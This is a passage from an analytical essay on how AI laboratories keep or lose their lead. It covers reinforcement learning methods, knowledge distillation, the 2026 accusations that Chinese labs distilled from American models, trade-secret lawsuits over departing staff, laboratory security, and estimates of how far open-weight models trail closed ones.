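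Others applied the method beyond mathematics. In SWE-RL, which *Reasoning Beyond Limits* covered two months after R1's release, a model repairs faulty software and earns a reward based on how closely its fix resembles the one programmers made. The model solved 41.0% of a standard set of real software problems. DeepSeek had listed the inability to use tools such as calculators among R1's weaknesses. In May 2026, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* used GRPO to train models that use tools while solving mathematics problems, still with a simple program checking the answers.

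## Training on a rival's outputs: the distillation dispute of 2026

OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers was the first of many. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and several US agencies accused a growing list of Chinese laboratories of doing this on a huge scale. There is fairly good evidence that some of them did, but much less evidence that copying explains how quickly they follow the leaders. The second point matters more for the question of monopoly, because guarding access to its model would lengthen a leader's lead much only if followers depend on copying.

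### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it at Google to train a small network to imitate a large one, or a group of networks whose predictions they averaged. These larger systems were accurate but too slow to serve many users.

A network gives each possible output a score, *z_i*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

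*q_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)*

*T*, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities, so the student learns more from the unlikely outputs. Suppose a teacher is continuing "The cat slept on the" and gives the only three possible words scores of 6, 4 and 0.

| | "sofa" | "bed" | "carrot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities at *T* = 1 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Teacher's probabilities at *T* = 2 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
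| Target if the student gets only the teacher's word | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Training shifts the student's score for each word in proportion to the gap between the target and the student's own probability. Suppose the student starts by giving each of the three words a probability of one third. If its target is the probabilities at *T* = 2, the gaps are +37 percentage points for "sofa", −7 for "bed" and −30 for "carrot", so a single example teaches it that a bed is a sensible place for a cat and a carrot isn't. If its target is only the word "sofa", the gaps are +67, −33 and −33, so training lowers the scores for "bed" and "carrot" equally.

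Hinton and colleagues tried distillation on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors on the test when trained alone, and a large one made 67. When the small network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities had indicated which other digits looked a little like a 3. In speech recognition, a single distilled network kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by averaging ten models.

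Training a student model to match a teacher's probabilities can pass on much of how the teacher generalises, including things that never appear in the examples. But the developer needs access to those probabilities. A company has them for its own models, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Customers of a closed model usually get only text.

### Training on text alone

A rival without the scores can collect the teacher's answers to questions and fine-tune its own model to predict them. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a reply to Anthropic published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that "synthetic data" would be a better name for this. The teacher in the example would write "bed" about 12 times in 100, so a rival could estimate its probabilities by repeating the question. This is impractical for long answers because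 the teacher almost never gives the same one twice.

A student model can still learn facts and style from the teacher's text, as well as ways of solving a problem if the text includes the teacher's reasoning. The teacher can also grade the student's answers, which provides a reward for reinforcement learning on tasks that a simple program can't check.

In an early test, reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and frequent use of lists, but they were no better at programming or exam questions than before. Most of this training lowered their scores on Natural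 Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Imitation therefore worked quite well for one narrow skill but not for ChatGPT's abilities in general. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than training on more conversations. The result weakens the argument of Sernau's "no moat" memo, which relied on similar ratings.

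Gudibande and colleagues used small student models and simple methods, and they warned that using the teacher in reinforcement learning might work better. DeepSeek reported a more favourable result for distillation in its R1 paper. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and the resulting model solved 72.6% of AIME 2024 problems. The same base model reached only 47.0% after a long run of reinforcement learning on its own attempts, so a small laboratory would gain more from a good teacher's outputs than from knowing how the teacher was trained.

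The two results are compatible. Alibaba's base model was much stronger than those of 2023, and most of the examples were about reasoning, the skill that AIME tests. The examples also contained full chains of thought, like those OpenAI hid in o1. Hiding the chains of thought probably protects a company better than hiding the algorithm would.

Text copied from other companies' models may now be mainly a starting point for training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that laboratories use such text to prepare a model for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which produces the big improvements. Zyphra distils other companies' models too. The essay gives cost as the main reason for distilling, since paying human experts to write examples is slow and expensive. If that is right, a laboratory that lost access to other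 companies' models could replace most of what they provide by spending more.

### The accusations

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House select committee on China. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI also complained about other Chinese developers and university laboratories. Google and xAI have made similar accusations, according to Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to the same committee.

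Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June the company named Alibaba as well, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from the American think tank SCSP.

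| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What they sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for use in reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Software engineering and long tasks |

Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers and caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. It also says that when it launched a new Claude model during that period, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If true, this is hard to explain as ordinary use, but outsiders can't check it, and SCSP describes all these counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

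Anthropic also makes the broader claim that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it gives no measurements to support this. It knows how many answers the accused laboratories collected, but not what they did with them or how their models would have performed without them. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it sells the model that rivals are allegedly copying and supports limits on chip exports to China, which would look ineffective if Chinese laboratories were catching up by themselves.

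The dispute widened over the summer. In July Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On September 8 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the government's disclosures nor Anthropic's show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. Also in September, Anthropic raised its figure for Moonshot to more than 23 million exchanges, and on September 30 OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot too (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

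Anthropic responded by using software to look for patterns of large-scale copying, checking new accounts more strictly, and exchanging information with other laboratories. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. That is difficult, and Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that existing defences of this sort often reduced quality too much to be practical.

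### Replies from China and elsewhere

China's government has responded in more detail than the companies have. On September 9, its commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened to retaliate if the US government used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In July, Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) had reported Beijing's accusation that American firms were training on Chinese models.

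American companies do learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the start-up Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but began the fine-tuning with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This was legal because Kimi K2.5 is open, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. The ministry is therefore right that the technique is common, but this doesn't answer the charge that Chinese laboratories used false accounts and broke the terms of service.

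Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which calls for sanctions, acknowledges the objection that American laboratories trained their own models on text scraped from other people's websites. It also accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much a model gains from distillation.

Some researchers doubt the specific charge against Moonshot. They point to the lack of published evidence and to technical innovations in Kimi K3, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). New design ideas would show that Moonshot can do original research, but they would not rule out copying in fine-tuning.

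### What Chinese documents show

Reuters looked for evidence that didn't come from the accusers. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and published its findings on November 17. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes several projects:

- In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples in two languages.
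- In April 2025 Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models.
- In February 2026 researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to produce such plans.

Chinese companies have also built software to automate the work and hired people to prepare the data. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to put cheap AI into factories, but they don't tell companies to distil American models.

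The review shows that the practice is widespread and that many of its users openly acknowledge it. It provides less evidence about frontier models, since the projects above transferred particular skills, usually to smaller models, and GPT-4o was an old teacher model by 2026. Such records can't show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

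The people Reuters interviewed disagreed about the importance of distillation, and both sides have reasons to slant their answers. A US official said Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### The alleged copying in proportion

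The exchanges are numerous, but they contain little text compared with a pretraining dataset. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 300 million tokens, about one fifty-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which it pretrained V3. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges come to 46 billion tokens, or 0.3% of 14.8 trillion. Even if Moonshot's exchanges were ten times as long, the share would be only 3%. A laboratory copying on this scale would still need to pretrain its own model and have the chips to do it.

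The numbers are large compared with fine-tuning data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in the third stage of training R1. Its alleged exchanges with Claude are less than a fifth of that number, while Moonshot's are nearly 29 times as many. A large supply of good examples could save a laboratory a lot of money and many failed experiments, especially with AI agents, whose work is hard to demonstrate cheaply any other way. These counts cover only the Claude traffic that Anthropic detected.

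A laboratory also needs skill to choose the questions, discard bad answers, run its own reinforcement learning afterwards and find ideas that no teacher's answers reveal. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from laboratories with a lot of compute, and sees little reason to expect those with less to innovate faster. Distillation helps such a laboratory reproduce what a released model can do, but it offers no obvious way to surpass the teacher.

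The timing is further evidence, though weak. SCSP reproduces an index of many tests on which Chinese models closed most of their gap with American ones between September 2023 and January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic published its first count. The gap had widened again by November 2025. Undetected copying may have contributed to the earlier gains. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service.

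On this evidence, distillation probably saves followers time and money in the later stages of training but helps much less with the base model. Moonshot would hardly have made 23 million requests if the saving were worth nothing. Nobody outside these laboratories can say how many months it saves, because that would require comparing two versions of the same frontier model, one trained with the copied data and one without.

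### Two restrictions at once

On November 26, 2026, Reuters reported that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had made distillation harder and that Chinese laboratories were falling behind schedule. Private defences seem to have become a real obstacle to copying, although Just Security had argued that they would not be enough to deter it.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date, and one insider partly blamed the safeguards, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot's work had also slowed. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company switched to other American models as teachers.

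But on November 19 the United States had also restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. According to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), suppliers now need a licence if a data centre provides Chinese firms with more computing power than about 750 NVIDIA H100 chips. That is very little for training a frontier model. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 of them would need about four years to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024. Cornelißen, citing The Information, writes that NVIDIA chips rented abroad had been crucial to Kimi K3.

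The larger expected delays come from the loss of chips. Before the chip rule threatened a further delay, Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year. That was a slip of only about a month, and the insider attributed only part of it to the safeguards. The chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. These longer delays are forecasts, and all the figures come from anonymous insiders.

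Even the first delay is hard to interpret. GLM-5.5 is four times the size of Z.ai's existing 750-billion-parameter model, and training a model that large could easily take longer than planned for ordinary engineering reasons. Moonshot's case doesn't show how a laboratory would do without good teacher models, because it switched to Google's and Meta's. Strong open-weight models can also serve as teachers, and Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, suggests that they may be easier to distil from than closed ones. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete block would cause only a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories, since the big technology companies have plenty of their own data.

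The two restrictions also interact. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese developers because they are short of computing power and can pay once for an expensive answer, then use it many times. Having fewer chips gives them more reason to copy, but they also need chips to train on what they copy. A laboratory that loses both chips and access to a rival's outputs may therefore be delayed by more than the two separate effects combined, in which case no fixed share of the delay can be attributed to either restriction.

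Comparing Moonshot with Z.ai may eventually be more informative than the delays are. Moonshot rents its computing power abroad, while Z.ai has begun to use its own data centre with Chinese chips. Both have lost easy access to the same teacher models. If Moonshot falls behind much more than Z.ai during 2027, chips are the more likely cause. If both fall behind about equally, the safeguards become a better explanation. Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, built on its 750-billion-parameter model, and says a new design makes it perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

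## Staff moves and trade-secret lawsuits

Researchers know how their employer trained its model and can take that knowledge to a competitor, which safeguards against distillation don't prevent. Companies try to limit the loss of this knowledge with contracts, lawsuits and tighter security. In California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, the law helps them a good deal when an employee takes files, but very little when the employee takes only what they remember.

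### Hiring from rivals

The eight researchers who wrote the Transformer paper left Google over several years. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited a similar number within weeks. Mark Zuckerberg named 11 recruits in a June 30 memo, which the press soon published. Seven came from OpenAI, including people who had worked on its reasoning models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In July, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had hired about two dozen people from Google DeepMind in six months. Eight employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

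In January 2026 OpenAI rehired three senior researchers from the start-up Thinking Machines, including two of its co-founders. In July Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees over trade secrets about consumer hardware (Law360, *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*). A month later Apple said that at least 11 more people had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). OpenAI then alleged that one of its former employees had given Apple files about an unreleased AI product (Law360, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

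These groups are small compared with workforces of thousands. But perhaps only a few dozen people understand a new training method well, so a rival can gain much of a company's exclusive know-how through one recruiting drive.

### What the law protects

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. To win a case under the main federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must also show that someone acquired, disclosed or used the information through improper means. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that training data, unpublished source code and new design choices can qualify as trade secrets, but anything generally known in the field can't.

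General skill is not a trade secret, because otherwise few people could change jobs within their profession. An engineer who has learned to recognise an unstable training run can use that skill at any employer, but can't take along a file with the exact settings of the former employer's best run. Knowledge of what the former employer tried without success falls between these two cases, since it may legally be a secret but nobody can deliberately forget it.

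The law also allows a competitor to work out the same method independently, or to discover it by studying a product it obtained lawfully. Unlike a patent, a trade secret doesn't let its owner stop an independent inventor.

Since 1872 California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Its courts also reject the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which lets a company in some other states argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that he or she is bound to use the company's secrets there. Beck Reed Riden traces this rejection to a 2002 case, in which the court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete. An engineer can therefore leave one San Francisco laboratory and immediately start work on the same problem at another.

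English courts enforce non-competes if they are reasonable. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind held some staff in Britain to such clauses and paid them while they waited, often six months for people working on Gemini and up to a year for senior researchers. Google said it used the clauses selectively. A year is a long wait in this field because methods become about 2.8 times as efficient in that time, if the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated. Specific secrets lose value during the wait, though the researcher's general skill hardly does. This makes a paid waiting period more useful to a laboratory than most lawsuits, but it only delays the loss and doesn't bind the British staff's colleagues in California.

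### xAI against Li and OpenAI

xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on August 28, 2025. Li had joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers and had access to components across all of xAI's technology, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. xAI alleged that he uploaded its data to personal storage on July 25, 2025, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. He had also sold about $7 million in xAI shares. xAI said that he later admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025)).

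The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. In early September Judge Rita Lin barred Li from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI withdrew his job offer.

That month xAI also sued OpenAI. It alleged that Li had taken the entire source code of its Grok model, that another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied code to his own device, and that a finance executive had brought along its data-centre plans. The secrets it listed included:

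- Grok's architecture, training and fine-tuning processes
- the design of the chip clusters that run the model for customers
- methods for cabling, powering and cooling data centres
- product plans, supplier prices and future research

Much of this list is engineering and purchasing know-how, which a rival would struggle to infer from Grok's answers. In its reply, OpenAI (2025) denied improperly encouraging xAI's staff to leave. It said it had offered Li a job on July 28, three days after the alleged upload, and that Fraiture had deleted his copies before starting work.

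Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). xAI had to give facts suggesting that OpenAI had encouraged the theft, or had acquired or used what its recruits took. The restraining order xAI had won against Li had kept him out of OpenAI, so xAI could hardly argue that he had used its secrets there.

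xAI's second attempt concentrated on Li's job interview. OpenAI commonly asks candidates to present a past project, and Li had worked on reinforcement learning for Grok 4. According to xAI, his slides covered its training recipes, which of them had worked best and what had gone wrong. The first page carried the words "confidential material". This is the practical knowledge that a competitor would otherwise have to buy with failed runs.

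Lin rejected this version too in her June 15, 2026 *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California). She reasoned that asking candidates about previous work is a normal part of hiring and doesn't amount to asking for secrets. xAI had not alleged that Li displayed the slides, and it was unclear how much detail they contained. The label might have referred to his own confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. Even if Li revealed secrets and OpenAI knew it, passively hearing them would not count as acquiring them under the Act.

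xAI filed notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit on July 13 (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). The same day OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. Appeals there commonly take a year or more, so the dismissal may well stand until late 2027. The suit against Li hadn't settled what OpenAI learned either. When asked in that case whether he had shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI, Li invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

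Lin found that xAI had not alleged enough to hold OpenAI responsible, but she did not rule out a leak. If higher courts agree, job candidates can reveal a good deal of know-how in interviews without legal consequences for the company that hears it. A company that knowingly used a secret it had heard could still be liable, but its rival would have to prove the use.

The law firm Beck Reed Riden considers proving misuse of a secret the hardest part of trade-secret cases. In 2019 a court accepted indirect proof against AllRide, a self-driving car company. An expert testified that AllRide could not have independently developed the abilities it demonstrated only ten weeks after an employee left a rival. In another case, a program had the same odd bugs as the one it had allegedly copied. Language models seldom offer such clear signs. DeepSeek independently found some of the core ideas behind OpenAI's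 o1 and quickly matched its performance, so the speed with which a lab matches a rival is weak evidence of theft.

### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors had an easier task with Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, because they could show what he had copied. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential Google material to his personal cloud account, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Meanwhile, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

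In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*). On August 20 the judge threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and held that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four related investment entities. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

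To convict someone of stealing a trade secret, prosecutors must prove that the person knowingly took it, meant it to benefit someone else and knew the owner would be harmed. They don't have to prove that a competitor used it, so Ding could be guilty even if his files never improved anyone's model. The reported evidence doesn't show that they did. The threat of prison may deter other engineers from downloading files, but it doesn't stop them from using what they remember at another laboratory.

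### How quickly secrets leaked in older industries

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield studied a random sample of 100 American firms from 13 manufacturing industries. He found that new technology typically took about a year to leak out, and that new processes tended to leak more slowly than new products. A training method is closer to a process, since customers use the model without seeing how the company made it.

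Mansfield found that technical information reached competitors in several ways. Engineers changed jobs and talked to colleagues at other firms, suppliers and customers passed on information, and competitors read patents and took products apart. Some firms made little effort to keep secrets because they thought it futile.

AI differs from these industries in some ways that make methods easier to keep secret and others that make them harder. A rival can buy a machine and dismantle it, but a closed model runs on its owner's computers, so buying access reveals much less. However, many of the leading laboratories are close together in a state without enforceable non-competes, and they pay very large sums for one another's staff. New methods can also be used sooner, because a laboratory that already has the chips and a good base model can try a new training method at once, while a manufacturer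 that learns a rival's process may need a new factory. DeepSeek's final reasoning runs, for example, took less than twelve days.

Companies that have information about a rival's work still need time and money to use it. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products and found that, even with a finished product to examine, imitating one cost about 65% as much as the original development, on average, and took about 70% as long.

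### Aschenbrenner on algorithmic secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that a laboratory's algorithmic secrets may be worth more than its chips, and that laboratories hardly protect these secrets. OpenAI, where he was a researcher, had fired him two months earlier, and he and the company disagree about whether his security warnings contributed to the firing.

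He estimates that better algorithms improve the efficiency of compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2. If American laboratories kept their discoveries secret, a competitor without them would need 10 times as much compute for the same result after two years, and 100 times as much after four. He guesses that export controls on chips triple the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories, and argues that leaked secrets could easily cancel that out. He also expected laboratories to need a new approach as they ran short of training text, and a stolen breakthrough of that kind could be worth far more than a year of ordinary improvements.

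At the same time, he wrote, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or limits on who could see what, and researchers talked about their work at parties. He wrote that a Chinese laboratory could offer $100 million to someone who knew all the secrets.

His arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on how long a secret lasts. At his rate, a one-year lead in methods is worth a factor of 3.2, and a four-month lead only about 1.5. To gain the larger advantages, a leader would need to prevent both leaks and independent discovery for years. Progress may also be much more uneven than his yearly rate suggests. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that a few large innovations account for most of the gain, a year's secrets will usually be worth a factor of less than 3.2, and occasionally much more.

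Aschenbrenner also expected gaps to widen among the leading laboratories, and between them and open models, as the laboratories stopped publishing. But open models have stayed within a few months of closed ones. At least some of this progress, including much of the work behind reasoning models, didn't depend on stolen secrets, though he could attribute the rest to the leaks he had warned about.

### Security since 2024

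Laboratories have become more careful since he wrote. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided sensitive projects, including o1, into "tents", whose members could discuss the work only with others admitted to the same project. OpenAI also moved some technology to computers cut off from outside networks, and blocked internet connections it had not specifically approved. These measures may have protected o1 before its launch, but OpenAI's lead lasted only about four months afterwards.

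Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls in May 2025, including a limit on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The limit makes weights harder to steal because a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 fills hundreds of gigabytes. It can still leave the training method exposed, since a description of that fits in an email. Anthropic did not claim that the controls would stop the most capable government hackers or every trusted insider.

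xAI told the court that it restricted access to Grok's code to a small group, limited outside transfers and monitored unusual downloads. It alleges that Li still uploaded the whole code base. Ding began uploading Google's files in May 2022, but the authorities didn't arrest him until March 2024. Such cases can't show how common theft is, because undetected thefts never reach court. Stricter limits on what each employee can see might prevent some thefts, but they would also keep a company's researchers from helping one another.

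### A recipe without the team

The case against Aschenbrenner's estimate is that a secret loses much of its value outside the laboratory that developed it. Collins found that scientists couldn't build a new laser from written instructions alone. Someone with Ding's 2,000 pages would still have lacked Google's chips and the engineers who kept them running. Cottier guessed that even a full set of hyperparameters would save a follower only 8% of its compute. A laboratory also has to adapt a borrowed method to its own data and software, which may involve more failed runs.

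Hiring whole groups of researchers partly solves this problem, because they bring practical experience and know how to work together. Meta could also offer them money, data and chips on a scale that few other companies can. The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg's memo. Even with the recruits' knowledge and these resources, Meta's models trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's that summer. But nine months is a short time to rebuild a research organisation, and nobody outside Meta can say how far behind it would have been without the recruits.

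The secrets that are easiest for a departing researcher to take to a rival may also be the easiest to rediscover. The central idea behind R1 fits into a few sentences, so a researcher could easily take it along, but DeepSeek and the Allen Institute both arrived at it without such a researcher. Thousands of small decisions about data, chips and failed runs are harder to pass on or to work out from outside. A laboratory's lasting private advantage is more likely to come from that accumulated know-how than from a single idea, unless the idea works only at a scale that rivals can't afford to test.

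## How far followers lag, and how much of the lead is compute

In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly three to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on the tests used and what counts as catching up. The two leading closed laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, were much closer to each other. A study of 809 models attributes most of the progress at the frontier to compute, but its data are too limited to show how much know-how separates one leading laboratory from another.

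### Turning scores into months

No single test can follow AI models for long. When the best models approach 100%, the test no longer separates them, and a test that is hard enough for new models gives old ones almost nothing. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that scores on each test rise along an S-shaped curve:

*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))*

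*C* is the model's capability, *d* the difficulty of the test and *s* the steepness of the curve. On a hypothetical test with *d* = 140 and *s* = 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 scores 12%, one at 150 scores 88% and one at 170 scores 99.8%, so the test is nearly useless for comparing models above 170. A statistical fit estimates every model's capability and every test's difficulty together, using models scored on several of the same tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It leaves out models with fewer than four test results.

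An online tracker, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), turns scores into a lag with a simple rule. If an open model with score *S* comes out on date *D*, and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached *S*, then

*lag = D − T*

The tracker uses a different scale, the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026). For GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the calculation goes like this:

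1. GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, 2026, and scored 51.
2. The first closed model to reach 51 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on March 5.
3. The two dates are 103 days apart, so the lag is 3.4 months.

The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60 and was only a week old. The 3.4 months are therefore how long ago closed models first reached GLM-5.2's level, not how long open models would take to reach 60.

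The measured lag can be very different on another index. On Epoch AI's scale, GLM-5.2 scored 152.7, and the first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, with 153.4. By the same rule, GLM-5.2 was 6.9 months behind, twice as long. Neither index always gives the longer lag. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has the longest lag on the tracker, at 9.8 months, but was only about three and a half months behind on Epoch AI's scale.

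### Estimates from three to ten months

Epoch AI has estimated several times, using different methods, how far open models trail closed ones. In October 2025 it compared the dates on which closed and open models had reached each level on its index. In May 2026 it took the best open model available on each day of the year and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. An October 2026 estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, covers only cybersecurity. It uses a separate index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen tests, mostly of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

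The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to break into.

An independent comparison of 17 benchmarks, also from 2026, measured the time from when the first closed model passed a given score, such as 40% or 45%, to when the first open model did. Nine of the benchmarks were public, and the questions in the other eight were wholly or partly private.

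*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, August 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era, it uses suitable tests to measure how long open models took to match the era's first important closed model.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1–5.3), or 7 points |
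| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
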